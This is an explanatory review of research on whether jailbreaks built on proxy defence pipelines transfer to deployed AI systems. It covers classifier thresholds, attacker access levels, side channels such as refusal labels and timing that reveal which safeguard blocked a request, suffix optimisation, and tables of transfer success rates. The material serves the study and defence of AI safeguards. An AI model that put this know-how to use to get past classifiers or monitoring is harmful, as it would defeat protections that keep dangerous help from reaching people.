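# Do jailbreaks transfer between AI systems with different safeguards? Attacks built on proxy defence pipelines

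## What is a defence pipeline, and what does it mean for a jailbreak to transfer to one?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a biological weapon, but this training sometimes fails. A jailbreak is an input written to get the harmful help from the model anyway. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, acknowledges in its announcement *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

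Developers of the strongest models therefore add safeguard models, which are separate classifiers, usually smaller than the main model, that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. Every request and answer must pass these safeguards, which together with the main model form a defence pipeline. An outside attacker normally cannot inspect the deployed system, called the target pipeline. But anyone can download open models, build a stand-in from them (a proxy pipeline), search it for weaknesses and try the resulting jailbreak on the target. This works only if the jailbreak transfers, meaning that it succeeds on a system other than the one the attacker developed it on.

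### The path of a request

A defence pipeline can consist of an input classifier, a model and an output classifier. The input classifier reads the user's request first and gives it a score between 0 and 1 for how harmful it looks. If the score reaches a set threshold, the model never receives the request. Otherwise the model replies, possibly with a refusal. The output classifier then scores the reply, and the user sees it only if that score is also below a threshold.

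McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, treated the pipeline as a wrapper that turns one system into another. Write q for the request, m(q) for the model's reply, f and g for the scores of the input and output classifiers, and s and t for their thresholds. Then, in slightly simplified notation:

```
pipeline(q) = m(q)            if f(q) < s and g(m(q)) < t
pipeline(q) = an empty reply  otherwise
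```

The formula has no separate case for the model's own refusal. A refusal is one possible value of m(q), and because it is harmless, it passes the output classifier and reaches the user. An attacker can therefore get past both classifiers and still receive a refusal. McKenzie and colleagues needed a separate measure of success for this reason, so they scored the returned answer against the original harmful question, however the attacker had reworded it. A jailbreak that gets through because it now asks about something harmless receives no credit.

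Deployed pipelines often depart from this layout. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer in batches as the model produces it, alongside the request. Reading both helps because some answers look harmless without the request. Anthropic's red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 to the newer one. The newer design's rate is about half the older one's, but two vulnerabilities are too few for a firm comparison. McKenzie and colleagues had instead hidden the request from their output classifier. They reasoned that, because the attacker writes the request, text that fools the input classifier might also fool any later classifier that reads it.

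The need to save compute also affects how a pipeline is arranged. In a later design by Cunningham and colleagues, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes roughly a tenth of it to a more accurate one that uses more. A system can also continue the conversation after a block. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, the system hands the request to a less capable model, which answers instead.

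### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several safeguards, so that an attack must get past all of them. McKenzie and colleagues take the idea from safety-critical fields outside AI, citing McGuiness (2001) for the term and Reason (1990) for the Swiss cheese model, which illustrates the same idea. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the cases it misses. Harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. How much the safeguards protect together depends on whether their holes are in different places, and nobody can assume in advance that they are.

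By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI used the phrase to describe their own practice. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with refusal training, classifiers on requests and outputs, and retrospective analysis of misuse. Its companion post on the model's cybersecurity safeguards also lists access controls. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, describes a further layer, in which Claude gives a short safety assessment of each conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and falsely flagged 1% of harmless ones. They come too late to block the response, but they can bring the conversation to a human reviewer.

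OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring under one heading. In an outside test of the company's GPT-6.2 Astra, one layer of defence compensated for another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant without the system-level classifiers rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening, while variants with the full production safeguards refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even with the classifiers off. The model's own resistance can also weaken from one release to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after it saw jailbreak resistance regress.

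Defence in depth includes more than the pipeline. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from a governance research group, covers five practices: filtering of training data, later training of the model, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. An attacker whose jailbreak defeats the pipeline may still have their account closed.

### Thresholds and refused harmless requests

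Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off, because a lower one generally misses fewer attacks (false negatives) but refuses more harmless requests (false positives, or over-refusal). Suppose an input classifier gives an attacker's disguised request a score of 0.4 and a nurse's honest question about overdoses a score of 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 blocks both, 0.45 blocks only the nurse's question, and 0.6 blocks neither. No threshold blocks only the attacker's request, because the classifier wrongly scored it lower than the nurse's question.

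Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. At first, the safeguards blocked almost all biology queries. Two months later, the company rewrote the rules from which the classifier learns, retrained it, and cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. It reports that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and on professional research that could be used for good or harm. Retraining can therefore reduce wrongful blocking without an equivalent loss of protection, whereas moving a threshold only trades one for the other. Retraining does not always avoid that trade-off, however. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique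 in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine coding and debugging.

Research pipelines refuse far more harmless requests than commercial ones. McKenzie and colleagues set every pipeline they compared to refuse 15% of a collection of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. These rates come from different sets of requests, so they are only roughly comparable. McKenzie and colleagues' strict setting favoured the defender, because the same classifiers would let more attacks through at a threshold that a commercial service could tolerate.

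### Counting successes

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer within a stated number of tries. The rate depends on how many tries are allowed. McKenzie and colleagues, for instance, ran one attack for 40 rounds on each request and counted the request as a success for the attacker if any round worked.

The same success rate per try can produce very different success rates per request. Suppose an attacker makes forty tries at each of ten harmful requests, and ten of the 400 tries succeed, a rate of 2.5% per try. If the ten successes fall on ten different requests, the attack success rate per request is 100%. If they all fall on one vulnerable request, it is 10%. If every try had the same independent 2.5% chance, the expected rate would be about 64%, since the chance of failing all forty tries at a request is 0.975^40, or roughly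 0.36.

Which of the two matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. The developer's monitoring may detect failed attempts on the target pipeline, while failed attempts on a proxy only use computing time, which is much of a proxy's appeal.

Studies also differ in what they count as harmful. McKenzie and colleagues counted only answers that an automated judge gave its top score. Cunningham and colleagues accepted an answer if it met at least half as many points of a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer did. They called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" only if it produced such answers to more than five of eight questions, and they reported the number of these vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. Anthropic states that its first generation of classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. Because standards differ between groups, comparing the 4.4% with the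 86% is much more informative than comparing it with a percentage from another group's test.

### Transfer to new requests, to another model, to another pipeline

Researchers use the word transfer for three different events, and a high rate for one of them implies little about the others.

A jailbreak may carry over to new harmful requests on the same system. One that works across many different harmful requests is called a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it works on a majority of the target questions in one domain. Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the most worrying kind, because a narrow jailbreak unblocks only one specific behaviour and the attacker has to start again for the next. Attackers can search for universal jailbreaks deliberately. When McKenzie and colleagues looked for text that would get requests past a classifier, they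 judged each candidate by its average effect over a sample of requests, which favours text that does not depend on any one question.

A jailbreak may transfer from one model to another. In this case, the attacker uses the same question and input on a different model, with no classifiers involved. For the jailbreak to succeed, the second model only has to respond to the input much as the first did.

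A jailbreak may also transfer to another pipeline, where the model, the classifiers, their thresholds, and even the number of checks and what each one reads can all differ at once. The attacker's single input has to get past the target's input classifier, draw a harmful answer from the target's model, and make the model phrase that answer so that it gets past the output classifier. Suppose a jailbreak built on a proxy has a 60% chance of succeeding at each step. If the chances are independent, which they may well not be, it succeeds at all three about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Other things equal, this makes transfer to a pipeline the hardest of the three kinds of transfer, though a target with lax thresholds could still be easier to jailbreak than the proxy.

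The requirements also conflict, because disguising text to get past the classifiers tends to make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguised both the request and the reply, using Claude Opus 4 and GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. This difference worried them because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

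McKenzie and colleagues saw the same tension from the attacker's side, on a pipeline they had built around the open model Qwen3-14B. An attack called PAP, which rephrases requests persuasively and uses no feedback from the system, did well against the bare model. Against their best pipeline, it never succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests. Their own staged attack, which defeats the components one by one and then combines the parts, did worse than PAP on the bare model but reached a 71% success rate on the pipeline. The staged attack used feedback from the pipeline, including which component had blocked each request. An attacker who works from a proxy doesn't get this feedback from the target.

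## What access does the attacker need to the proxy and to the target?

An attacker who searches for a jailbreak by trial and error learns mainly from failed attempts, and what they can learn from each one depends on how much of the system they can see. McKenzie and colleagues classify the attacker's access along two axes. Separability is whether the attacker can run the components of a pipeline one at a time, and opacity is whether the attacker can see inside a component or only sees its final decision.

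### The access grid

With separable access, the attacker can query any component on its own and see its output. With semi-separable access, every request must go through the whole pipeline, but the attacker can tell which component blocked it. With inseparable access, the attacker sees only what the system as a whole returns.

On the other axis, white-box access includes a classifier's scores and its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the score. With black-box access, the attacker sees only whether a classifier accepted the text and what the main model wrote. The two axes give six combinations.

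| | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| **Separable** | The attacker runs each component alone and sees its scores and gradients. *(The proxy in a transfer attack)* | The attacker runs each component alone and sees only "accept" or "block", or the model's reply. |
| **Semi-separable** | The attacker sends requests through the whole pipeline, learns which component blocked them, and sees scores as well. | The attacker sends requests through the whole pipeline and learns which component blocked them. *(McKenzie and colleagues' main staged attack)* |
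| **Inseparable** | The attacker sees at most one score for the whole system. | The attacker sees an answer or a refusal, with no sign of where the refusal came from. *(The target in a transfer attack)* |

The lower two white-box cells are mostly theoretical, because an attacker who can read each classifier's score also knows which classifier blocked a request, and an attacker who has the components' weights can run each component separately.

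White-box access helps most when every attempt is blocked. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more, and a disguised request scores 0.98. The attacker changes a few words and the score falls to 0.90. An attacker with white-box access sees the lower score and keeps the change, while one with black-box access sees only that both requests were blocked and can't tell which came closer to passing.

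A transfer attack uses separable white-box access to the proxy and inseparable black-box access to the target. An attacker who builds the proxy from downloaded models automatically has the required access to it. McKenzie and colleagues used only part of that access, because their search on the proxy relied on the classifiers' scores and not the gradients.

Separable access to the target would make the attack pointless, because it would let the attacker run the target's main model without the classifiers, leaving only the model's own refusals to overcome. The same access to a proxy is useful because the attacker wants clues to what might work on other systems, not the proxy's answers.

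An attacker might have access to the target's classifiers but not to its main model. McKenzie and colleagues point out that companies often offer classifiers as separate services, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, which checks any text a customer submits. If such a service closely resembles the classifier in a deployed pipeline, the attacker can practise on that layer alone.

### What testing the layers separately saves

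Suppose an attacker has ten candidate texts for each layer of a pipeline, and exactly one works on each layer. With separable access, the attacker can test the candidates one layer at a time. Without it, the attacker can only submit complete combinations and see whether the whole attack succeeds. For c candidates per layer and n layers, the worst case is c × n checks with separable access and cⁿ without it.

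| Layers | Separate testing: at most (on average) | Combinations: at most (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 (11) | 100 (50.5) |
| 3 | 30 (16.5) | 1,000 (500.5) |

The gap arises because an attacker who tests candidates separately can discard each one that fails. When a combination fails, the attacker cannot tell which part failed and has to retry each part in other combinations. The gap is smaller if good candidates are common. If three of the ten candidates work at each of three layers, the attacker needs to try about 36 combinations on average, compared with about 8 separate tests.

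Semi-separable access gives the same worst cases as separable access, 20 and 30, as long as the attacker works from front to back. The attacker finds a text that gets past the input classifier, keeps it fixed, and moves on to the next component. But each check takes more work because the request has to pass through everything in front of the component under attack. McKenzie and colleagues used 507 GPU-hours, or about $1,000, on their semi-separable attack. The output classifier took 436 of those hours, and they could reach it only by having the main model write an answer each time. Developing the classifier jailbreaks on the proxy took 15 GPU-hours, or about $30. Separability explains only part of the difference, since the proxy search also had access to scores and involved far fewer runs. Neither figure includes the considerable cost of finding a configuration that worked.

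The arithmetic also holds only if a text that works alone still works in combination. McKenzie and colleagues found that the parts can interfere with each other, for instance when the text meant for the output classifier distracts the model from the question. They assembled four complete attacks from parts that had each done well, and some worked better than others. An attacker can therefore use separate tests to make a shortlist, but still has to test it on a whole pipeline.

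In a transfer attack, the attacker runs that final test on the target and again has to try combinations. Ten candidates for each of two classifiers make 100 pairs. Testing every pair with the full forty rewordings of one harmful question, as in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, would take 4,000 requests, and a good pair might still fail on that question. The attacker could save requests by dropping poor pairs early. McKenzie and colleagues compare this to a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of coins among slot machines with unknown odds.

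To save time, they skipped this step and picked the best candidates by checking them against the target's classifiers one at a time. Their 33% attack success rate in the transfer setting therefore relied on somewhat more access than the bottom right cell of the grid allows.

### How a pipeline reveals which component blocked a request

A pipeline is inseparable only if all its refusals look alike from outside, which is hard to achieve. A classifier's block often triggers a fixed message, while a model words its refusals differently each time, so an attacker who keeps receiving an identical sentence can guess that it came from a classifier. A slower refusal also suggests a later component, because an input classifier can block a request before the model has written anything, while an output classifier needs at least part of an answer to check.

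Either clue can turn an inseparable system into a semi-separable one. In the three-layer example, this would cut the attacker's worst case from 1,000 checks to 30.

Security researchers call such clues side channels because the information escapes through the system's behaviour rather than its intended output. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that developers can easily close all of them, and cite a timing attack on RSA encryption that Brumley and Boneh demonstrated in 2003. McKenzie's team found that the 2025 deployments of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 leaked information about the blocking component, and used these leaks to find jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI later patched some of the flaws.

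In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, a plain-language summary of the STACK research, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) call knowledge of the blocking layer "critical" to their 71% success rate. The transfer attack had a 33% success rate, but the difference can't be attributed to that knowledge alone, because the transfer attack also differed in the classifiers it trained on, the feedback it used and the amount of computation.

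Some of this information is public by design. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* lists separate formats for different refusals. The response carries a machine-readable label when a classifier intervenes, while a refusal from the model itself arrives as ordinary text. A companion page, *Refusals and fallback*, adds that a classifier refusal usually names the policy area, such as biology or cybersecurity, and can arrive before any output or partway through an answer. OpenAI also has a dedicated error code for requests it blocks on cybersecurity grounds, and the error can interrupt an answer.

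A company that builds an application on Claude can use these labels to detect when a classifier has declined a harmless request and automatically send it to another model. But the same labels give an attacker semi-separable access without the need to study wording or timing. Anthropic has made this information more expensive in some areas. For example, it charges for biology refusals even when they arrive before any output, which it says disrupts attempts to circumvent its safeguards at scale. An attacker who learns from thousands of such refusals has to pay for each one.

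The labels do not show everything that happens inside the pipeline. If the second stage of Anthropic's two-stage system clears an exchange that the first stage flagged, the user receives a normal answer with no sign of the flag. A pipeline can therefore be semi-separable between the model and its classifiers, but much closer to inseparable between the classifiers themselves.

### What the attacker still has to assume

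Even with complete control of a proxy, the attacker has to make assumptions about the target, starting with what kind of pipeline it is. McKenzie and colleagues' transfer attack has separate parts for an input classifier, a model, and an output classifier that reads the finished answer. They expect the attack to be ineffective against a classifier that reads the answer while the model is still writing it.

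Anthropic's newer system departs further from that layout. Its first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's activations (the intermediate results of its computation). An outsider cannot run this probe without the main model. A proxy builder could add a probe to an open model, but it would read the activations of a different network. Developers publish a fair amount about their designs, which makes guessing easier, but a published design may no longer be in use.

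The attacker also needs to be able to send requests to the target. McKenzie and colleagues present their result as evidence that attackers can design such attacks without access to the target. To use the attack, however, the researchers sent the target up to forty differently worded requests for each harmful question.

Those requests are of little use unless the attacker can tell which replies succeeded. In the experiments, the automated judge rated how specific and convincing each answer was. An answer can be both and still be wrong, and a person who needs a chatbot's help to build a weapon is unlikely to know enough to notice. If a system passes blocked requests to a weaker model, the attacker could also mistake that model's answer for the target model's, although Anthropic's API names the model that wrote each answer.

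Finally, the attacker has to finish before the developer closes the account. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Safety checks* describes how this works for GPT-5. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds receives errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. It can also block a single end user of an application if the company behind the application attaches an identifier to each user. OpenAI asks these companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so how well a ban works depends partly on how well the companies can identify their users.

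Researchers are often exempt from rules that ban users for harmful requests. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that some of their exploratory work on Claude involved enough harmful requests that they would have been banned if Anthropic had not approved the experiments. A transfer attack needs far fewer requests, so they consider it less likely to attract attention. But a monitoring system could still detect a pattern in forty requests about the same weapon, many of them blocked.

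### Searching on the target instead

An attacker can also skip the proxy and search for jailbreaks directly on the target. The feedback then comes from the target, but there is very little of it. A strong classifier blocks every early attempt, so the attacker can't tell which attempts are better.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI companies' safeguards, published an automated attack that overcomes this problem. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack needs just one bit of information per query, namely whether the classifier flagged the exchange. In the grid, this is semi-separable black-box access, because the attacker has to distinguish a classifier's flag from a refusal from the model.

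The attack was tested in November 2025 on the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse. Developing a jailbreak took about 660,000 queries and $330 for Anthropic's classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 for OpenAI's input classifier. Both jailbreaks also worked on harmful questions that were not used to develop them.

Davies and colleagues scored the answers against a list of specific technical details, a test that few attackers could apply themselves. On Anthropic's system, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% when they added simple measures such as asking again. On OpenAI's, it rose from 0% to 75.6%. These averages leave out empty replies, so they overstate what an attacker would receive from a typical request.

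Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against its classifiers. However, Davies and colleagues note that their search set off many flags and that they ran it from accounts exempt from bans. They write that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on standard accounts. Their attack dealt only with the classifiers, and they relied on a jailbreak found by humans to get past the main model's own refusals. They did not consider classifiers whose decisions vary strongly at random between queries.

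The few hundred dollars cover only the queries. Developing the method took months of research, and Davies and colleagues note that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. UK AISI adds in its summary, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. Both companies have since developed specific countermeasures, so the query counts apply to their defences as of late 2025.

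A transfer attack leaves few traces on the target compared with the direct search. At forty requests per question, an attacker could ask 16,500 questions before matching the 660,000 queries that the direct search needed. But the targets differed greatly in strength. McKenzie and colleagues transferred their attack to a research pipeline they had built, whereas Davies and colleagues defeated two of the strongest commercial systems of the time.

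Davies and colleagues also write that attacks which use the target's own decisions typically do better than attacks that rely on transfer alone. They knew of no transfer attack that had produced a universal jailbreak for biological misuse against either company's classifiers. This second point is weak evidence against transfer, because most of the earlier methods they list did not target classifiers. Their comparison does not show how well a proxy built to imitate one of these pipelines would have worked.

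An attacker has little reason to build a proxy when attacking the target directly is cheap. In July 2026, FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the STACK work, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A proxy is most attractive against systems like the last two, where an attacker who searches directly risks spending a great deal, or losing the account, before finding a jailbreak that works.

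## How often do jailbreaks found on one model work on another?

Most tests of jailbreak transfer involve single models rather than whole pipelines. Researchers develop a jailbreak on one model, the source, and try it unchanged on another, the target. Success rates range from zero to 100%, depending on the type of jailbreak, the pair of models, and how the researchers count successes.

### The suffixes of 2023

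The best-known result on transfer dates from 2023. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for a suffix, a string of text that the attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. They wanted one that makes a model begin its answer by agreeing to help, because a model that has begun this way tends to go on and give the harmful content. For models M and harmful requests q, the search minimises, in simplified notation:

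```
loss(suffix) = - sum over all M and q of log p_M(agreeing opening | q + suffix)
```

The loss falls as the models become more likely to agree to the requests. Because the loss is summed over 25 requests and up to four models, the search favours suffixes that do not depend on any one request or model. At each step, the search uses gradients to shortlist replacements for single tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), tries a sample of them, and keeps the best. This method, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), usually produces suffixes that look like gibberish.

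GCG needs white-box access, so Zou and colleagues ran it on Vicuna and Guanaco, two early families of open models. They then added the finished suffixes to 388 new requests and tried them on commercial models.

| Attack success rate (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
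| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Text optimised on small open models clearly affected large commercial ones, which was new at the time. But in the highest figures, a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes worked. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also generated eight answers to each input and counted a success if any was harmful. The second row shows the better result of two suffixes, and an attacker would have to query the target to learn which one was better. Some of the effect on GPT-4 required no optimisation, since asking it to begin by agreeing raised the rate from 8% to 13.1%.

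Joining three optimised suffixes into one raised the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 from 29.1% to 24.2%, because GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification. Searching longer for a suffix could also reduce transfer, even as the loss on the source models kept falling.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) later found transfer much less reliable. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, they tested GCG suffixes on 13 open models and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent. Much depended on how the developer had trained the target to be safe. Suffixes transferred to many models fine-tuned on examples of good answers, even ones that refused a range of harmful requests without a suffix. They did not transfer to models such as Llama 2 and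 Gemma, which were trained with preference optimisation, a method that uses comparisons between better and worse answers. These models were extremely hard to jailbreak even with suffixes optimised on them directly.

Closely related models did not reliably share weaknesses either. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* reports no transfer between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, in either direction, and little transfer to GPT-4. When Meade and colleagues optimised three suffixes on both Llama 2 versions together, two of the three produced no harmful answers from those same models. Zou and colleagues had reached 84% success on new requests with a suffix optimised on the smaller version alone. GCG's results evidently vary a lot from run to run, so one successful suffix is weak evidence of how well the next will do. Meade and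 colleagues claim that GCG does not reliably find widely transferable suffixes, but they do not deny that such suffixes exist.

Transfer was rarer still for image jailbreaks, which target models that read pictures as well as text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimised images to make harmful answers more likely and tested them on more than 40 open models. Every image worked on the model it was optimised on, but almost none worked on any other, even when the two models shared a vision component or a language model. An image optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

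The exceptions were near-copies of the source model. Schaeffer and colleagues had another model score how harmful and useful the answers were. On three models that differed from the source only in some extra training data, the image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. On a version of the source trained for three passes through the data instead of one, the image raised the score only from about 30% to 40%.

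A jailbreak image optimised on eight near-copies of a target usually worked almost perfectly on that target. The attack failed only on a model trained in two stages instead of one. Few attackers could assemble eight near-copies of a commercial model, so the result is of limited use to someone building a proxy from unrelated open models.

A newer method has weakened the negative finding. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents UltraBreak, which restricts the images the search can produce and changes the search's objective. Its jailbreaks transferred significantly better than those from earlier methods, so the 2024 failures were probably due partly to the search methods, not only to the models.

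### What plain requests achieve

An attack deserves credit only for harmful answers that the attacker couldn't have obtained by asking plainly. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, September 2026) compared plain requests with five attacks that rely on a source model's gradients. It allowed 15 tries at each of 100 harmful requests, both for the attacks and for the plain requests, and counted a request as a success if any try worked.

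| Attack success rate (%) | Vicuna | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 83 | 7 | 5 |
| I-GCG | 91 | 8 | 2 |
| DSN | 93 | 13 | 2 |
| GCG | 100 | 15 | 2 |
| AmpleGCG | 98 | 16 | 5 |
| Adaptive | 100 | 9 | 44 |

Plain requests succeed 83% of the time on Vicuna, so the high success rates of all five attacks there are less impressive than they look. On GPT-4o, the best attack succeeded 16% of the time, and plain requests succeeded nearly half as often. On Claude Sonnet 4, four of the attacks did no better than plain requests. The difference between 2% and 5% is only three requests and could easily be chance, but the fifth attack, Adaptive, reached 44%, which is far too high to be chance.

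Some attacks made success less likely. I-GCG scored 8% on Llama 3, where plain requests scored 22%. If a study reported only the 8%, the attack would seem to have caused some successes, when it had probably made them less common.

The baseline also has to allow the same number of tries as the attack. Increasing the tries per request from 5 to 80 raised the success rate of plain requests from 58% to 98% on Vicuna, but only from 7% to 11% on GPT-4o and from 5% to 9% on Claude Sonnet 4. Extra tries therefore inflate the results much more on weakly trained models, where attacks also look most impressive.

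### One source model and 45 targets

Jailbreaks developed on one model can succeed at widely different rates on others. In *JailBound* (November 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues developed attacks on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and tried them on 45 other models. A language model first wrote jailbreaks in ordinary language for 169 combinations of harm, setting and tactic. A search then adjusted the source model's numerical representation of the text to make the model more likely to agree and less likely to refuse, and software converted the result back into text.

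Wu and colleagues ran two versions of the search. The first favoured attacks that scored well and were stable under small changes, and the second favoured attacks that were sensitive to small changes. The second version did worse on the source model but better on every target. Averaged over both versions, the transferred attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1, 43.9% on a Gemma model and 67.7% on OpenChat-3.6, a small open model.

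Commercial models were generally more resistant, but there was considerable overlap. Gemini 3 Pro, at 47.5%, was more vulnerable than the Gemma model, and the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, at 24%, was less vulnerable than GPT-5.1. Being from the same family as the source model made no obvious difference, since the rate was 41.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and 44.4% on a Mistral model of similar size. The commercial services may also have applied their own filters, so their figures may not reflect the models alone. Wu and colleagues stress that they did not isolate the causes.

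They also reported how often the jailbreaks worked before optimisation for the open models, but not for the commercial ones. On the Gemma model, the original jailbreaks worked 15.7% of the time, so the search on Qwen nearly tripled the rate. On the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the originals worked 23.8% of the time, and the search added almost nothing. The 20.8% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could therefore be mostly due to the search or mostly due to the original wording.

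Transferred attacks sometimes did better than attacks developed on the target itself. On Qwen2.5-32B, attacks optimised directly on the model had an average success rate of 20.1%, while those transferred from the smaller Qwen averaged 56.5%. The direct search may have worked badly on this model. Either way, the success rate of direct attacks is not an upper limit for transferred ones.

None of these measurements covers the strongest models of late 2026, and FAR.AI's cost estimates give only limited evidence about transfer between them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so presumably at least some of the attacks that worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on those two models.

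### Absolute and relative transfer

In their May 2026 survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Xu, Hu and colleagues compare 13 attacks on the same targets. They developed jailbreaks on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B) and tested them on three open targets (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B). For each attack, they report the average success rate on the targets and a transfer ratio, the success rate on the target divided by that on the source.

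| Attack | Success on targets (%) | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 43.4 | 0.46 |
| PAP | 35.8 | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | 32.3 | 0.43 |
| ActorBreaker | 30.6 | 0.62 |
| PAIR | 28.4 | 1.34 |
| Flip | 22.9 | 1.32 |
| DrAttack | 11.4 | 2.62 |
| GPTFuzzer | 7.8 | 0.31 |
| CipherChat | 3.7 | 0.14 |

The two columns can rank attacks very differently. DrAttack fails almost nine times in ten but has the highest ratio because it did so poorly on some source models. Xu and colleagues measured its direct success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet at only 2.5%, for example. LLM-Adaptive's success rate falls by more than half in transfer but is still the highest on the targets. Success on the target is what matters to an attacker, while the ratio is more useful for studying how much two models have in common.

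Xu and colleagues suggest that ratios above 1 occur when the source is better defended than the target. An attacker who builds a proxy usually has the reverse, a weaker open model as the source and a stronger commercial system as the target. The survey's averages mix sources of very different strength, and all three targets are open models, so the averages probably overstate the transfer such an attacker could expect. The table also lacks a figure for plain requests.

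### Optimised strings and ordinary language

Attacks written in ordinary language often did much better on commercial models than optimised strings did. In Luo and Han's tests on GPT-4o, three of four attacks that disguise a harmful request as part of another task succeeded 80% to 98% of the time, while the five gradient-based attacks succeeded 8% to 16% of the time. The disguise attacks had 36 tries per request and the gradient-based attacks had 15, but this explains little of the gap, since plain requests with 36 tries succeeded only 8% of the time. On Claude Sonnet 4, the same three disguise attacks succeeded 60%, 24% and 0% of the time.

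But attacks written in readable language don't always transfer. Luo and Han tested well-known templates that give the model a fictional persona. These scored 33% to 64% on GPT-3.5 in two of three cases, but at most 1% on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, lower than plain requests. Luo and Han attribute this to safety training against fixed personas. PAP, the persuasion attack that did well against McKenzie and colleagues' bare model, reached 41% on GPT-4o. On Claude Sonnet 4 it reached only 3%, compared with 9% for plain requests given the same number of tries.

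The distinction between strings and language is also not clear-cut. Adaptive, the one gradient-based attack that did well on Claude Sonnet 4, appears to be the attack that Xu and colleagues call LLM-Adaptive, which they classify as working on whole prompts as well as single tokens. Its success may therefore come partly from text that a person could read.

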